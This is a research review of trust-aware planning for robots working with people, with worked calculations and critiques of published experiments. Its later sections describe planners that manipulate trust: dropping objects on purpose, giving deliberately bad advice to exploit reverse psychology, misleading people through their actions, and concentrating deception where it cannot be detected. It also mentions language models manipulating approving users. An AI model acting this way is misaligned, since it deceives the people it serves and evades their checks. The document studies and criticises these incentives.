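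The experiments are good evidence that the order in which the robot takes the objects matters, but they don't show that a robot needs to estimate trust to find a good order. A robot with a fixed rule to take the cheapest objects first would have behaved in much the same way. An estimate would be more useful if people differed in how soon they were ready to let the robot take the glass, but no condition in the experiments tested this.

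The fit to people's choices gives only weak support to the trust-behaviour model. Its log-likelihood was −153.37, compared with −156.40 for the model with fixed intervention rates (higher is better). But the trust-behaviour model has two free parameters per object, and the simpler model has one. Akaike's criterion, a common way to compare models of different sizes, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, so the three additional parameters almost exactly cancel the gain of 3.03. Chen and colleagues attribute the low log-likelihoods of both models to large differences between participants.

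Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two conditions either. This is only weak evidence against the policy, which depends on trust being high only when the robot reaches for the glass. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes affect trust more than later ones. In the other condition, people who let the robot take the glass at the start gained a lot of trust from seeing it succeed, which made up for the people who intervened. In both experiments, participants with higher trust intervened less, as the model predicts.

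### Failing on purpose

A robot that always succeeds can only gain from more trust, so Chen and colleagues also simulated one that would drop the glass 90% of the time and planned with that failure rate. Letting this robot take the glass scores an average of $0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 9 = -7.8$ points, so the team does better if the person intervenes. The best policy was to start with the glass, while the person was still wary enough to intervene.

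They then allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for clearing a bottle from 1 to 0.3. Under the best policy, the robot now reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person took the can, trust was already low, and the robot could reach for the glass without failing on purpose. If the person did not intervene, the robot deliberately dropped the bottles before reaching for the glass, so that the person would probably intervene then.

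Dropping three bottles loses at most 0.9 points. It offsets this loss if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. With the original reward of 1 per bottle, the increase would have to be about 38 percentage points, so the strategy depends on the bottles being nearly worthless.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy had a mean reward of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. The difference is statistically significant but is only about 6% of the standard deviation between runs. It still shows that more trust can mean worse results. The policy that maximised trust also started with the glass, but for a different reason. The person was most likely to intervene early on, and so not see a failure. If they did see one, they had less trust to lose at that stage.

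Chen and colleagues describe the deliberate failures as calibrating trust. The person does become more realistic about the glass, but also comes to believe, falsely, that the robot can't handle a bottle. This is unavoidable in the model because a single level of trust affects the estimates for every object. The robot also corrects a false belief only if doing so earns more reward. If it overestimated its own chance of dropping the glass, it would teach the person to distrust it needlessly.

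Dropping bottles made some sense for an arm that had no way to talk. A robot that could speak could tell the person that it usually drops glasses, and still clear the bottles. This would lower the person's expectations for glasses without passing off a deliberate failure as a real one. The model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, which would no longer hold once someone noticed that the drops were deliberate. No participants took part in this version of the task, so it is unknown whether people would respond as the model predicts.

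People respond to information aimed at their level of trust. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients with help from a simulated AI assistant. When trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. When the assistant gave reasons for its advice at low trust and reasons why it might be wrong at high trust, inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38% and decisions became up to 20% more accurate. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance but didn't help people who trusted the assistant too little.

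These interventions used ratings that participants gave after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interaction alone, they couldn't reliably detect when it was especially high or low. A planner that infers trust only from people's behavior may therefore choose the wrong intervention, even if the rest of its method is sound.

### Asking for help

Besides warning someone, a robot can hand over a task that it may fail. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves while a person supervises. For each object, the robot either tries by itself or asks the person to steer its arm with a joystick. It succeeds with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, where an obstacle blocks the direct path. The team earns 3 points for a success,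 loses 4 for a failure, earns 1 when the robot asks for help, and gets nothing if the person interrupts an attempt.

The human model has only two levels of trust, high and low. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted it to the behaviour of 33 people, without using their trust ratings. For easy objects, people almost always let the robot continue. For hard ones, they did so 94% of the time if their trust was high and 43% if it was low. The fitted chances of ending up with high trust were:

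| Event | Starting from high trust | Starting from low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Success, easy object | 100% | 0% |
| Failure, easy object | 29% | 0% |
| Request for help, easy object | 100% | 0% |
| Success, hard object | 100% | 64% |
| Failure, hard object | 67% | 12% |
| Request for help, hard object | 100% | 13% |

Success with easy objects never restored trust, which seems to conflict with the strategy of clearing bottles first. This may be because the model has only two levels of trust, so it can miss small improvements. Easy successes may instead reassure someone new to the robot but not someone who has just seen it fail.

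From these estimates, Mangalindan and colleagues computed the best long-term policy, in which the robot never asks for help with easy objects and asks for help with hard ones unless it is at least 73% sure that trust is high. A simple calculation gives the same threshold. If the person lets the robot try a hard object, the attempt earns $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 4 = 1.25$ points on average. After allowing for interruptions, trying is worth 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low, compared with 1 point for asking. The two options are equally good when the probability of high trust is 0.73.

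Planning for later trust therefore seems to have made little difference. Mangalindan and colleagues write that the robot asks for help to build trust, but their estimates suggest that the main benefit of asking a distrustful supervisor is that the team gets 1 point instead of a likely interruption. If the model treats interruptions as failures, as it does here, an attempt at a hard object restores low trust about 29% of the time, more than twice as often as a request for help. But attempts also destroy high trust about 10% of the time, which requests never do.

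In a test of the policy, 18 other people worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust, collecting 40 objects with each. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other one ($p = 0.0007$). Participants also rated the trust-aware robot as more trustworthy, at an average of 50.7 against 44.9 ($p = 0.03$).

The robot that ignored trust never asked for help because people in the first study had interrupted 18% of attempts at hard objects, which made trying worth slightly more than asking (1.02 points on average, against 1). If they had interrupted slightly more than 20%, this robot would have asked for help with every hard object. By the same estimates, never asking and always asking for help with hard objects would both score about 76 points, and even a robot that people always trusted would average only about 79. The measured gain of 15 points is much larger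 than the model predicts, so luck or differences between the two groups of participants may account for part of it.

The finding that asking for help can raise trust is also uncertain. The estimate of 13% has an uncertainty of 17 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, provide some further evidence from 11 people who supervised a similar robot while keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. They rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each object, and the fitted rule for a request with a hard object was

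$$T_{n+1} = 0.92\,T_n + 0.52$$

plus noise. Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that asking raises trust because 0.52 is positive. But the first term shrinks trust at every step, so a request raises it only if it is below $0.52/0.08 = 6.5$. Someone at 5 would move to 5.12, and someone at 7 to 6.96. Participants' average ratings were mostly around 7, so asking for help mainly prevented the larger drop that a failure would have caused, to about 6.0.

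The cursor task also affected reliance. With hard objects, the fitted chance that a person with a trust of 7 let the robot continue was 87% when their engagement in the cursor task was 8 on a scale of 0 to 10, and 67% when it was 5. Reducing trust from 7 to 3 while engagement stayed at 8 lowered the chance less, to 75%.

Mangalindan and Srivastava used model predictive control instead of solving a POMDP because this model tracks trust and engagement as continuous quantities. Their robot plans a limited number of steps ahead, takes the first, and then plans again. This policy did better than the baseline for most participants.

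### Requiring a certain level of trust

In all these systems, trust matters only because it changes the reward. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes trust part of the task. An automated car has to visit three junctions in a given order, and when it reaches the last one, there must be at least a 50% chance that the driver's trust is 6 or 7 out of 7. On the way, the car meets pedestrians, obstacles and oncoming trucks. The driver may take over each time, and how the car handles these incidents affects trust.

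Temporal logic expresses such requirements with operators for time. A simplified version of their specification is

$$\neg\text{Low}\ \mathsf{U}\ \Diamond\big(G \wedge \Diamond(J \wedge \Diamond(L \wedge \text{High}))\big)$$

where $\Diamond$ means "eventually", $\mathsf{U}$ means "until", and $G$, $J$ and $L$ are the junctions. The nested brackets enforce the order. The condition $\neg\text{Low}$ is supposed to keep trust from falling too far during the drive, but the formula doesn't enforce it. If the part after "until" will eventually come true, it already counts as satisfied at the start, so trust may be low at any point before the end.

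An ordinary reward can't express the final condition, because that condition concerns the robot's belief about trust rather than the state itself. Yu and colleagues therefore build an automaton, a simple machine that tracks which parts of the specification the car has completed, and combine its state with the belief. A modified POMDP solver then looks for the policy most likely to complete every part.

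Yu and colleagues compared this policy with the shortest route in a driving simulator, where 21 people drove two versions of the task. The trust-aware car met the specification in 85% of drives and the shortest-route car in 77.5%, a difference of three drives if each rate is out of 40. Average trust was 4.6 for the trust-aware car and 4.4 for the other. They report no significance test for either difference, so the study mainly shows that the method runs with real drivers. Some participants said they would have trusted the car more if it had braked earlier for pedestrians, but choosing a different route could not change when the car braked.

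### More options and learned policies

Larger tasks make planning harder because the model needs more data and the solver more computation. Mangalindan and colleagues note that this is often why researchers give trust only two levels. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) avoids long-term planning by applying a contextual bandit to trust. The bandit learns from experience which option yields the highest reward in each situation, but ignores how that choice affects later situations. Srinivasan and Thomason object to an earlier bandit method for choosing what kind of decision support to show people, because it assumes that their reliance on each kind is stable. In practice, people's experience with the support changes their trust and therefore how they use it.

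A robot can also influence trust through what it says after a failure. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares apologies, promises, explanations and denials after a delivery robot fails. Long explanations were the most effective at restoring low trust, while denying the failure was the most effective at preventing a loss of trust. The study estimates these effects but leaves the design of a policy to future work. A planner that chose among these responses only to keep trust high would learn to deny the robot's failures, so it would need an objective other than trust.

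In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), task success was lowest when trust was highest. The simulated people and robots follow rules the researchers chose, so the result is a caution about what to optimise, but it doesn't show how real teams behave. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes aiming for enough trust for the situation, which changes even when the robot works normally. The robot would monitor behavioural signs of trust and adapt to them, but people would make the decisions that require value judgements.

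## Learning a teammate's priorities while trust changes

In Chen and colleagues' table task, everyone worked with the same points, so the robot only had to estimate their trust. In many tasks, people also disagree about what matters. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024) gives the example of a rehabilitation robot whose patients differ in how much pain they will accept for a faster recovery. If the robot doesn't know a patient's priorities, it can try to learn them from whether the patient takes its advice, but the patient's trust in that advice changes at the same time.

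*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a search mission in a video game. The participant plays a soldier who searches a series of buildings, some with gunmen inside. At each building, a drone reports the chance of a threat, and a robot advises the participant either to call an armoured vehicle or to go straight in. The vehicle prevents injury but takes about 15 seconds to deploy. The participant makes the final decision.

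### The trust-aware Markov decision process

The state in this model is the person's trust $t$, between 0 and 1, and the robot's actions are the two pieces of advice. The robot and the person each have a reward function of the form

$$R = -w_h h - w_c c, \qquad w_h + w_c = 1$$

where $h$ is the cost of an injury and $c$ the cost of lost time. Their weights may differ. In the simulations, meeting a threat without the vehicle has $h = 10$, and calling the vehicle has $c = 10$.

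The bounded-rationality disuse model predicts what the person will do. It extends the plain disuse model by assuming that people who ignore the advice choose by the noisy-rational formula, using their own weights:

$$P(\text{follow}) = t + (1-t)\,q, \qquad P(\text{reject}) = (1-t)(1-q)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the person would have chosen the recommended action anyway. The person therefore rejects a recommendation only if they decide to ignore it and then choose a different action.

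Trust follows the Beta model. Advice counts as a success if it gave the person at least as much reward as the alternative would have, given what was in the building. The person's values therefore affect their trust. Suppose the robot advises going straight in and there is a gunman inside. The advice fails for someone with $w_h$ above 0.5 but succeeds for someone with a lower $w_h$, who would rather be injured than lose time. A robot with the wrong weights will misjudge which of its recommendations succeeded.

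The robot learns $w_h$ by updating a belief about its value after every choice and using the belief's average as the estimate. When it gives advice, it considers the expected reward at the current building and the effect on trust at later ones.

### One building and two people

Suppose the chance of a threat is 60%. One person is cautious, with $w_h = 0.75$, and the other is in a hurry, with $w_h = 0.5$. Both have a trust of 0.6, and the robot advises them to go straight in. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the model gives:

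| | Cautious | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of calling the vehicle | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Expected cost of going straight in | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Chance of calling the vehicle without advice | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of rejecting the advice | 35% | 5% |

If the robot initially gives the two types equal probability, its estimate of $w_h$ is 0.625. If the person rejects the robot's advice, the probability that they are cautious rises to 0.88 and the estimate to 0.72. If they follow it, the probability falls to 0.40 and the estimate to 0.60.

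When a person rejects the robot's advice, their trust does not affect what the robot learns about their weights. The probability of rejection contains the factor $1-t$ whether or not the person is cautious, so the factor cancels in Bayes' rule. When the person follows the advice, the robot learns less about their weights the more they trust it. At a trust of 0.2, following the advice would lower the probability that the person is cautious to 0.25, since they were probably acting on their own judgement. At a trust of 0.9, the probability would fall only to 0.48.

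### When misaligned values cost trust

Bhat and colleagues simulated missions with many combinations of the weights that the person and the robot gave to safety and speed. When 70% of buildings held a threat, a cautious person ended up with very little trust in a robot that favoured speed. The same mismatch lowered trust much less when only 30% of buildings held a threat. A robot that learned and adopted the person's weights kept trust high in both cases.

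The model's arithmetic explains most of this. For a robot with equal weights, calling the vehicle has no immediate benefit, because even at a 90% chance of a threat, going straight in has an expected cost of 4.5, compared with 5 for the vehicle. A cautious person counts the robot's advice to go straight in as a failure at every building with a gunman inside, which is 70% of buildings in one mission and 30% in the other. If successes and failures had equal weight in the Beta model, trust would settle at 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. For someone who cares more about time than health, the same advice always succeeds, so adapting brings no benefit.

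Trust can also fall when values match. In the simulations, it was generally very low if both the person and the robot were extremely cautious, especially when threats were rare. With $w_h = 0.95$, the vehicle is worth calling once the chance of a threat exceeds about 5%, so the robot recommends it almost everywhere. Most of the buildings contain no threat, and the model counts each recommendation to use the vehicle there as a failure. Bhat and colleagues conclude that it may be better not to match such a person's values completely. But the result depends on the assumption that people judge advice by its outcome, and a cautious person may still think a precaution was right when no threat appeared.

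The simulated people also behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed, so these results show what the model implies rather than how people respond.

### Three strategies tested with people

The team's first experiment with this kind of mission used fixed weights. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 people each searched 100 buildings and rated their trust after every one. The team's trust model, which used reward to measure success, predicted these ratings with an average error of 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team suggested that a later robot could learn its teammate's preferences.

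In the later experiments, each participant completed three missions of 40 buildings, one with each of three robots. All three used the model above, but they differed in the weights they used:

- The non-learner assumed that the person had the same weights as the robot.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the person's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still gave advice based on its own.
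- The adaptive learner adopted the estimated weights as its own.

The order of the robots varied between participants, who didn't know which one they were working with.

*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reported results from 12 engineering students. The robots started with no information about people's priorities, so they treated every weight as equally likely. Participants reported significantly more trust in the adaptive learner than in either of the other robots on Muir's questionnaire, and they agreed with its advice more often.

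*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), by the same four researchers, describes two larger experiments with students. In the first, with 30 people, the robots started with a good estimate of people's weights, which the researchers had calculated from earlier participants' choices. In the second, with 24 people, they again treated every weight as equally likely. The averages were:

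| | Good estimate: non-learner | Non-adaptive | Adaptive | No estimate: non-learner | Non-adaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37 | 34 | 39 | 38 | 40 | 31 |
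| Team performance (0–100) | 61 | 60 | 56 | 46 | 49 | 52 |

Without a good starting estimate, the adaptive learner did significantly better than both other robots on the first three measures. Workload also differed significantly between the robots. Participants felt they performed better and were less frustrated with the adaptive learner, but their actual performance did not differ significantly. Performance was scored by combining remaining health and time according to the priorities each participant had stated beforehand. The University of Michigan announced that adapting improves team performance, which goes further than the results.

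The evidence for the benefit comes from few people. The 2024 chapter reports on the same 24 participants, who may include the 12 students, since the team was still collecting data when it published the students' results.

### What the two experiments imply together

The non-learning robot was a weak baseline in the second experiment because it used equal weights, while most participants cared more about health. With the simulation's costs, equal weights would give the robot no immediate reason to recommend the vehicle, even though 23 of the 40 buildings held a threat. The experiment therefore shows that learning each person's weights works better than using poorly chosen fixed ones. The first experiment found no benefit from learning, apparently because its one fixed weight already suited most participants.

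Average trust differed by only 0.02 between the robots, though thirty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from learning. The only significant difference was that participants were more willing to rely on the non-learner than on the adaptive learner ($p = 0.012$). Bhat and colleagues suggest that even slight adaptation may have made the robot less predictable. They also point out that all the participants were students at one university, as were the people whose data produced the starting estimate. In a more varied group, one weight would fit fewer people, so learning would have more to correct.

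The non-adaptive learner also did little better than the non-learner in the second experiment. Estimating someone's values apparently made little difference to their trust unless it changed the advice. Narayanan's *Building Human-Aware AI* (2026) similarly found that people were more likely to rely on AI recommendations if the system's behaviour showed values like theirs, but not if it merely claimed to share them.

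Participants trusted the adaptive learner more but did not perform better with it. Bhat and colleagues think that the drone's report and the displayed search times gave people enough information to decide for themselves, so they made much the same choices with every robot. Only the adaptive learner came to recommend what they would have done anyway. An agreement rate of 89% could therefore come from people who followed the advice or from people who ignored it but whose choices the robot predicted well, so higher trust may have had little effect on what participants did.

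The experiments don't test the simulation's finding about risk, either. Bhat and colleagues treat a mission with threats in 23 of 40 buildings as high-risk, but they ran no low-risk mission for comparison.

### Why someone rejected the advice

A person who calls the vehicle against the robot's advice may care more about health than the robot assumed, distrust its advice, or think the building is more dangerous than the robot does. The model can only partly distinguish these explanations.

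Suppose the robot from the worked example is also unsure whether trust is 0.9 or 0.3, and considers all four combinations of trust and weights equally likely. A single rejection raises both the probability that the person is cautious and the probability that trust is low from 0.5 to 0.88, because in the model a rejection is most likely when both are true.

Observing choices at more buildings helps to separate a person's priorities from their trust. A cautious person mainly rejects advice to go straight in, while a hurried one mainly rejects advice to call the vehicle. Once the robot knows which way someone leans, it can estimate trust from how often they follow advice that goes against their own preference. But a robot that adapts to the person's values soon stops giving such advice. The better it matches those values, the less it can learn about their trust from their choices. If it recommends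 the vehicle to the cautious person in the example, they will follow the advice 99% of the time with a trust of 0.9 and 92% of the time with a trust of 0.3. In these experiments, participants also rated their trust after every building, but a robot outside the laboratory would rarely have such ratings.

Perceived risk is harder to separate from values, as with Singh and colleagues' cautious driver. With the simulation's costs, calling the vehicle is the better choice when

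$$w_h(1+p) > 1$$

where $p$ is the chance of a threat. The product is about the same for someone with $w_h = 0.75$ who believes the reported 60% and someone with $w_h = 0.65$ who thinks the chance is about 85%, so they behave alike. If the robot assumes that everyone believes the report, it will eventually assign both of them a weight of 0.75. Showing them the same building a hundred times wouldn't help. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related problem in both economics and machine learning, where different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

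*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that uncertainty can nevertheless help a learner. Someone who always makes the best choice switches from one action to the other at a particular probability, and the learner can use this threshold to work out how they weigh the two kinds of mistake. In the search mission, a person who starts calling the vehicle at a one-in-three chance of a threat has $w_h = 0.75$. If every case were clear-cut, the person's choices would fit almost any threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions the learner needs to observe depends on how many fall near the threshold.

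The simulated drone is not ideal for this purpose, because its reports cluster around 10% for empty buildings and 90% for those with a threat. Anyone with a $w_h$ between about 0.53 and 0.91 should go straight in at 10% and call the vehicle at 90%, so a person's choices at most buildings reveal little about where in that range their $w_h$ falls.

Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the learner and the person know the same probabilities. This assumption fails in the search mission, where the robot has prior information about the buildings that participants never see. A participant could share the robot's values, trust it reasonably well, read the drone's report correctly and still disagree with the robot.

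*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. This distinguishes losses caused by relying on advice too much or too little from losses caused by misreading the available information. The comparison requires an agreed payoff, but participants in the search mission were free to set their own priorities.

A simple remedy would be to ask people, before they choose, how likely they think a threat is. Participants stated their priorities before each mission and their trust after each building, but the studies did not measure perceived risk. Bhat and colleagues also do not report how close the learned weights came to the stated priorities, which would have helped check the inference.

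Priorities may also change during a mission. The robots in these experiments assumed fixed weights, but someone who is running out of time may start taking more risks. If they then reject advice to call the vehicle, the robot can only attribute this to low trust or to priorities they had all along. In *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust* (2025), Bhat and colleagues used responses from online workers to learn weights that vary with the situation. A robot with these weights achieved better trust and team performance than one with constant weights, but only in simulation, at risk levels the researchers chose to bring out a difference.

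## When planning on trust becomes manipulation

A planner that tracks trust treats it like any other part of the state. At each step it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$R(t,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(t')\big]$$

where $t$ is the person's trust now, $t'$ their trust afterwards, and $V$ the reward that the robot can expect from then on. If $V$ is higher at some other level of trust, the planner will give up some immediate reward to move the person there, just as it would drive around a table to reach a door. Nobody has to instruct it to deceive anyone. The formula doesn't distinguish between clearing the bottles first, which shows the person something true about the robot, and dropping them on purpose to scare the person off the wine glass.

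In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define an objective as giving a system an incentive to influence someone if every optimal policy makes that person's state of mind develop differently than if the system had done nothing. The state of mind includes anything that affects how the person evaluates outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. For a simple class of problems, they prove that a system that maximises people's ratings will influence them if it plans far enough ahead and people give higher ratings on average once influenced.

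### Bad advice for people who do the opposite

In the search mission that Guo and colleagues simulated in 2021, where a robot advises a person whether to wear protective gear, the reverse-psychology model has the person follow the advice with probability $t$ and otherwise do the opposite. Suppose the robot puts the chance of a threat at 6%. With the costs that Guo and colleagues use, going in without the gear costs 12.2 points on average, and wearing it costs 50.7, mostly in lost time. The expected costs of the two pieces of advice are then:

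| Trust | Honest advice (no gear) | Bad advice (wear the gear) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19.9 | 43.0 |
| 0.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| 0.2 | 43.0 | 19.9 |

The robot can steer someone who always does the opposite of what it recommends as well as it can steer someone who always obeys. When trust is 0.2, it saves 23 points by recommending the gear. This advice will probably turn out to be wrong, which lowers trust further and makes the next piece of bad advice more effective.

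The robot does worst when the person's trust is at 0.5, and the fastest way to move trust away from that level is to lower it, because failures count for more than successes in the Beta model. If the person has 150 units of experience, one failure lowers their trust from 0.5 to 0.44, while one success raises it only to 0.53. The optimal robot therefore starts giving bad advice even when trust is slightly above 0.5, except at the last site, where later trust no longer matters.

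Under the disuse model, bad advice misleads people who follow it and has no effect on people who use their own judgement, so the robot gains nothing by giving it. The robot also benefits from high trust, because its information is better than the person's. But when Guo and colleagues had the planner treat the person's information as the accurate one, the planner preferred low trust.

Guo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated missions of 15 sites in each condition. These are the averages for an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33:

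| Robot assumes | People in fact follow | Reward | Final trust | Reward with trust bonus | Final trust with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | 0.22 | −833 | 0.35 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 | 0.22 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878 | 0.48 | −877 | 0.48 |
| Disuse | Disuse | −711 | 0.48 | −713 | 0.48 |

If people actually follow the disuse model, a robot that assumes reverse psychology loses 98 points and ends up with less than half the trust. A better sensor doesn't help. The same robot did slightly better with a sensor no more accurate than the person's own information, scoring −803 and ending with a trust of 0.24. Presumably a more accurate sensor lets the robot identify bad advice, and so give it, more reliably.

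The robot that assumes disuse always gives honest advice, and the table shows that this loses it 110 points if distrustful people really do the opposite of what it recommends. A robot that had to commit to one assumption would therefore score higher by assuming reverse psychology only if at least 47% of distrustful people behaved that way. The simulations had no human subjects, and the one study that Guo and colleagues cite for reverse psychology is about how people treat each other. It seems unlikely that nearly half of the people who distrust a threat detector would do the opposite of what it recommends when they could ignore it.

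The trust bonus in the table is an extra reward for advice that turns out to be correct. It starts at 30 points and shrinks to almost nothing by the last site. In the example with a trust of 0.2, honest advice at the first site earns about 27 more points in expected bonus than bad advice, slightly more than the 23 points that bad advice saves. At the second site, honest advice earns only 19 more. The bonus therefore only partly corrects the robot, and using it loses 65 points if people do follow reverse psychology.

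### A bonus that limits the loss

Guo and colleagues had chosen the size of this bonus by hand, with no guarantee of how much mission reward it might cost. In 2023, Guo and colleagues found a bonus that comes with such a guarantee. They used potential-based reward shaping, in which the additional reward at each step is a difference between two values of a function $\Phi$, called the potential:

$$R^t_n = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_n)$$

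When we add up these rewards over a mission of $N$ steps, with the usual discounting, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\gamma^{n-1}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_n)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_{N+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

The robot can't change the starting state, so the bonus amounts to a single reward for the state at the end of the mission. If $\Phi$ rises with trust, the robot can't gain by repeatedly breaking trust and rebuilding it, because each loss of trust brings a penalty.

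The bound on the loss follows in two lines. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the mission alone, $\pi'$ the best policy with the bonus, and $V$ the expected mission reward. Since $\pi'$ has the highest total,

$$V(\pi') + \gamma^N\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Phi(s_{N+1})] \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) + \gamma^N\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]$$

and therefore

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi') \;\le\; \gamma^N\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Phi(s_{N+1})] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]\big)$$

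The robot gives up mission reward only for a larger final bonus, so it can't lose more mission reward than the largest possible difference between two bonuses. A designer who will accept a loss of $\epsilon$ can scale $\Phi$ so that this difference is at most $\epsilon$.

Guo and colleagues make $\Phi$ proportional to $\alpha$, the person's accumulated good experience. The reward from $\Phi$ then totals $\epsilon$ times the share of advice that was correct, plus a constant. In a mission with 15 sites, $\epsilon = 30$ would add 2 points for each correct piece of advice, and $\epsilon = 300$ would add 20.

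They simulated people who follow reverse psychology, with a 6% chance of a threat at the first site. Without the bonus, the robot switched from honest to bad advice when trust fell below about 0.5. With $\epsilon = 30$ it stayed honest at somewhat lower levels of trust, and with $\epsilon = 300$ it gave honest advice in most cases. The loss stayed within $\epsilon$, as the theorem guarantees, but the theorem doesn't guarantee honesty. At a trust of 0.2, bad advice saves 23 points, which is more than even 20 points for a correct answer.

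### Misleading people without saying anything

A robot can also mislead people through its actions. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study people who don't know a robot's goal and work it out by watching the robot. They use "trust" more narrowly than Lee and See, to mean the assumption that the robot isn't acting to influence the person watching it.

In Losey and Sadigh's example, a robot and a person set a table in two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates per round, and both want plates on the table but would rather the other brought them. Carrying $u$ plates at once costs the robot $0.2u^2$ points and the person $0.25u^2$. Losey and Sadigh assume that if the person knows the robot's costs, the robot carries all four plates, so it scores 2.4 points and the person scores 4.

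If the person doesn't know how much effort it takes the robot to carry plates, the robot scores higher by bringing only one plate in the first round. A trusting person concludes that a second plate is too much effort for the robot, and carries two in the second round. The robot then scores 2.8 and the person 2, and only three plates reach the table. A suspicious person who reasons perfectly avoids this outcome if they already thought the effort was probably low, but not if they considered every level of effort equally likely.

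Such influence doesn't always harm the person. In a simulation of a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal, the best plan was for the robot to start by pulling the table away from the goal. The simulated person inferred that the robot placed a high value on saving effort, and took over. Both did better than when the robot helped from the start. When the simulated person learned nothing from the robot's actions, the pulling was wasted effort, and the plan could do worse than both alternatives tested.

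Ten people then used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum together with a robot. One version of the robot always helped, and the other began by pushing the pendulum the wrong way. The second version followed a fixed rule inspired by the trusting model, not a computed plan. With it, participants were active more of the time, but the pendulum was upright less of the time. Participants felt they understood both versions about equally well, but they agreed much less that the second was trying to keep the pendulum upright (an average of 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for the first).

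Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot successfully misled people and got them more involved. The ratings support the first claim, but the extra effort is harder to interpret, because a pendulum that keeps getting knocked over takes more work to balance, whatever people believe about the robot's goals.

### Deception where nobody checks

*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulated a version of the card game Cheat. An opponent lays cards face down and says what they are, perhaps falsely, and a player decides whether to challenge. A robot on the player's team knows whether the opponent is cheating, but the player doesn't know that the robot knows. Simulated players with low trust tended to do the opposite of what the robot advised.

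The researchers trained three policies on 8,000 recorded games. The first maximised the team's result. The second always received an extra reward for trust. The third, ToP-ToM, received that extra reward only when trust was below 0.5, according to the reward formula. The last two columns of the table show how often the robot successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful player.

| Policy | Correct decisions, low trust | Correct decisions, all | Reverse psychology, opponent cheating | Reverse psychology, opponent honest |
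|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random advice | 53% | 61% | – | – |
| Team result only | 73% | 74% | 3,484 | 454 |
| Trust always rewarded | 54% | 68% | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| ToP-ToM | 42% | 63% | 192 | 1,468 |

If the opponent is cheating and the robot advises against a challenge, a distrustful player challenges anyway, sees the cards, and learns that the advice was bad. If the opponent is honest and the robot advises a challenge, the distrustful player doesn't challenge, so the cards stay face down and the player never learns that the advice was bad.

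ToP-ToM used reverse psychology less than half as often as the policy that maximised the team's result. But 88% of its uses were in situations where the player couldn't detect it, compared with 12% for the other policy. Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi consider this a good balance between trust and performance, but it's also what one would expect from a robot that had learned to avoid detection. Language models trained on approval similarly confined their manipulation to users who rewarded it. With distrustful players, ToP-ToM's advice led to fewer correct decisions than random advice. All the players were simulated, so we don't know how real teammates would react.

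### Rewarding trust or calibration

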